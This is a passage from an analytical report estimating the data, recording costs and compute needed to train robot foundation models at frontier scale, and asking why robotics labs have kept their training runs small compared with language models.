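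To train a robot model with 5×10²⁶ FLOP, as much as Grok 4, a company would need about nine million hours of recordings by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Generalist had half a million hours by April 2026. It was adding 10,000 hours a week in November 2025, which is consistent with its dataset growing by at least 230,000 hours in the five months between GEN-0 and GEN-1. At 10,000 hours a week, recording the rest would take 16 years.

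The company could get there sooner by recording faster or by using each recording more than once. Training a language model four times on the same text helps about as much as training it once on 3.7 times as much new text. If this holds for robot recordings, 2.4 million hours, each used four times, would be enough.

| New hours per week | Nine million hours, used once | 2.4 million hours, used four times |
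|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 16 years | 3.7 years |
| 100,000 | 1.6 years | 4.4 months |

A rate of 100,000 hours a week is ambitious but not absurd. If each worker recorded for two-thirds of a 40-hour week, the company would need about 3,750 people, ten times as many as it would need for 10,000 hours. Dyna has already assembled more than a million hours of human video, though that video contains no robot movements.

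Storing and processing the recordings would also be a large job. Generalist's 270,000 hours took up dozens of petabytes, so nine million hours at the same size per hour would take up an exabyte or more. Processing them once at the speed of GEN-0's data pipeline would take five months.

#### The data bill and the compute bill

Grok 4's $490 million training cost, divided by nine million hours of recording, is $54 per hour. If each hour costs the company more than that to record, it will spend more on data than on the final training run. If the company reaches only 35% utilisation, the run would cost $800 million and the threshold would rise to about $90 per hour.

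Generalist's account of GEN-0 gives no price per hour of data, but wages set a rough minimum. The following figures are assumptions. If a worker costs $15 an hour and records for two-thirds of the time, each recorded hour costs $22.50. Adding 50% for devices, supervision and checking brings this to about $34. Steering a robot by remote control costs more. If the operator costs $30 an hour, wear on the robot costs $10 an hour, and half of the time yields usable recordings, each usable hour costs $80.

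| Price per recorded hour | Nine million hours | Compared with a $490 million run |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $90 million | 0.2 times |
| $34 (wearable devices) | $310 million | 0.6 times |
| $54 | $490 million | equal |
| $80 (remote control) | $720 million | 1.5 times |

Under these assumptions, the two costs are similar. If Physical Intelligence used wearable devices, it could pay both with the $1 billion it hopes to raise, but it could not also pay for research on the scale of the language companies. If a $490 million run were 9.6–22.6% of the company's research compute, the experiments and other research would cost another $1.7–4.6 billion. The whole project would then cost roughly $2.5–5.5 billion, which is more than the four robotics companies in the funding table have raised in total, but less than Anthropic spends on compute in two months.

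#### A full run and a capable robot

Nine million hours would be enough data for the company to use the compute efficiently, according to a rule derived from training on text, but would not guarantee a capable robot. If Dyna's scores kept rising with human video at the same rate, increasing the video from one million to nine million hours would raise its success rate on 14 tasks only from 53% to about 63%. A much larger network might do better than this trend, but the rule implies one with about 2 trillion parameters, which the company would have to shrink or run on servers.

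The recordings also have to be varied, so Generalist collects them in homes, bakeries, laundromats and factories. This makes recording slower and more expensive than the wage calculation suggests.

#### A moving target

Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and the compute used in frontier training runs has been growing fivefold a year. Since useful compute rises with the square of the data, a robotics company would need to multiply its hours of data by 2.2 every year to keep the gap constant. Generalist's dataset was growing faster than that in the winter of 2025–26, at a rate of about 4.4-fold a year. But adding a constant 10,000 hours a week would only double a dataset of half a million hours in the first year and increase it by half in the second, so Generalist has to keep raising its weekly rate to keep up.

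Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found that the cost of a frontier model's final training run, counting hardware and energy, had also grown, by 2.4 times a year since 2016. If that growth continued for two years from Grok 4's $490 million, a final run would cost $2.8 billion in mid-2027. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's plans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth.

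### The argument from the labs' behaviour

Several companies that build robot models already have far more compute than these models use. Epoch AI infers from this that the gap probably reflects limits on how well developers can use compute in robotics, rather than a lack of chips or willingness to scale. It emphasizes scarce data partly because of private correspondence with robotics experts and public commentary, such as a 2024 conference talk that compared the largest public robot datasets with the text used to train GPT-2.

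The gap inside single companies supports the inference. The table uses Epoch's estimates, including inherited compute.

| Company | Robot model | FLOP | Language model | FLOP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | ALOHA Unleashed, September 2024 | 3.6×10²¹ | Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | 1.6×10²⁵ | 4,400 |
| Meta | V-JEPA 2-AC, June 2025 | 2.3×10²² | Llama 4 Behemoth, April 2025 | 5.2×10²⁵ | 2,300 |
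| NVIDIA | GR00T-N1.5, June 2025 | 5.8×10²³ | Nemotron-4 340B, June 2024 | 1.8×10²⁵ | 31 |

Some of these are not the company's largest robot model. Meta also adapted NVIDIA's Cosmos, which lowers Meta's ratio to 37. None of the three companies was short of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 to 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025. In about eight hours, a million H100s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the compute used for GR00T-N1.5's robot training.

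Epoch's data doesn't include Gemini Robotics, Google DeepMind's main robot model, which weakens this argument. Google has perhaps the most chips of any robot developer, so it may have done a much larger robot training run than outsiders know. The small runs also have three other possible explanations that don't involve a limit on data or returns.

#### Language may pay better

Anthropic earned $1.72 in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026, while Physical Intelligence has no revenue yet. A language-model company that moved $490 million of compute to training a robot model might therefore give up some $840 million in sales. Chips are also scarce enough that hourly rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026.

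This explanation works only if larger training runs would produce better robots, but the gains would be worth less than what the same chips earn elsewhere. That could well be why nobody has trained a robot model with 5×10²⁶ FLOP, but it is a poor reason for not trying 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a run would cost about $16 million, which Anthropic spends on compute in less than four hours, and a lab that expected a much better robot would probably take the chance. The explanation also doesn't apply to Generalist or Physical Intelligence, which have no language business to protect.

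#### The companies with the data may lack compute

Google has the chips, but the largest known collections of recordings belong to start-ups such as Generalist and Dyna. If those companies could not afford to train on all their data, their small training runs would be weak evidence of how large a run the data could support.

Final runs alone cost too little to be the obstacle. By the rule for text, a final run on half a million hours of data can use about $2.6 million of compute, and one on Dyna's million hours about $10 million. The explanation therefore holds only if the cost of experiments is the obstacle, which is more plausible. If compute is split between research and final runs as it is at the language companies, a $10 million final run goes with $45–105 million of research compute. At LAP's ratio, it goes with about $800 million. Xiaomi ran short of compute in this kind of experiment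 and could use only a fifth of its recordings.

A compute shortage like that leaves room to scale up training, and money removes it quickly. The funding rounds of 2026 have probably eased it already, and NVIDIA is one of Generalist's investors. If compute was the obstacle, the companies with large datasets should train much bigger models in 2027. But even using all of Dyna's data efficiently would take only one-eightieth of Grok 4's compute, so the shortage explains only part of the gap.

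#### The labs may not have known

Epoch's survey ended in July 2025, before Generalist published its scaling results that November and before the 2026 experiments by Xiaomi, NVIDIA and Dyna. Labs that had not seen steady gains from more data had little reason to pay for a large training run.

If that was the reason, robot runs should have started to grow once the results were out. Investors have responded. *AI机器人黑马Generalist估值飙至30亿 通用模型或引爆行业ChatGP* (中财网, 2026) puts Physical Intelligence's valuation at $11 billion in August, and by October the company was in talks at about $20 billion. The same article quotes venture investors who warn that limited training data could keep fully general robot models years away. Training compute has grown less. NVIDIA apparently used no more robot compute to train GR00T N1.7 in April 2026 than it had for the model's predecessor, and Cosmos 3 Nano used only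 slightly more compute than the largest entry of 2025. However, a company that saw GEN-0's results in November 2025 would have needed time to raise money, collect data and rent chips, so its first large run might not appear before 2027.

The 2026 results also do not all support larger runs. More data kept helping, but more compute on public data alone did little to reduce RoboJEPA's prediction error. A lab that kept its runs small in 2025 because it had only public data therefore made a reasonable choice. That choice is decent evidence that extra compute would have achieved little on the recordings the lab had, but poor evidence about a run on ten times as many, which no lab could have tried.

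The argument is strongest for weather. Google DeepMind had a strong model and a proven use for better forecasts, and it could have trained a model with a hundred times GraphCast's compute in under an hour on a million H100s. If it didn't train such a model, neither competition from language models nor a lack of chips can explain why.

### What money can speed up

Chips are the easiest thing to buy. A hundred thousand H100s could supply Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours in about 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that the world had the equivalent of roughly 16 million H100s in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five largest AI developers probably used less than half of them. A buyer can also expand quickly. Anthropic's quarterly compute bill rose from about $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $9.9 billion in the third, and the company agreed to rent an entire xAI data centre with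 the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. A robotics company expanding that fast would pay a premium. At prices 30% higher, Grok 4's chip-hours would cost about $640 million.

A robotics company can also attach its policy to a larger backbone in weeks or months, without collecting data on the scale of a frontier run. The larger backbone needs a server to run on, which is becoming easier to arrange. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a scheme in which customers upload their recordings, adapt the company's newest model on compute it manages, and control their robots through its servers. A factory owner can use a better model as soon as Physical Intelligence releases it. Adopting larger backbones in these ways could close most of the gap in total compute within a year, but it would leave the compute used on robot data almost unchanged.

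Recording is slower because each hour of data takes at least an hour of somebody's time. A company can pay more people to record in parallel, but it has to recruit and equip them, find new places to record, and check the results. Materials labs can expand their data more easily because they need only computers to make it. With ten million processor cores, they could calculate the labels for a training run a hundred times larger than UMA-L's in four months to two years.

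Robots also have to be tested in real time. To detect a 5-percentage-point difference in success rate between two policies that each succeed about half the time, researchers need around 800 attempts with each. At two minutes per attempt, one comparison takes 53 hours of robot time, and a company may want hundreds of comparisons before it commits to an expensive final run. More robots would shorten the wait, but somebody has to build and maintain them. Protein developers also have to wait while a laboratory makes and measures their designs.

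A company that wanted to begin a frontier-sized robot training run in mid-2028 would already have to be recording about 100,000 hours of data a week, but it could wait until early 2028 to rent the chips.
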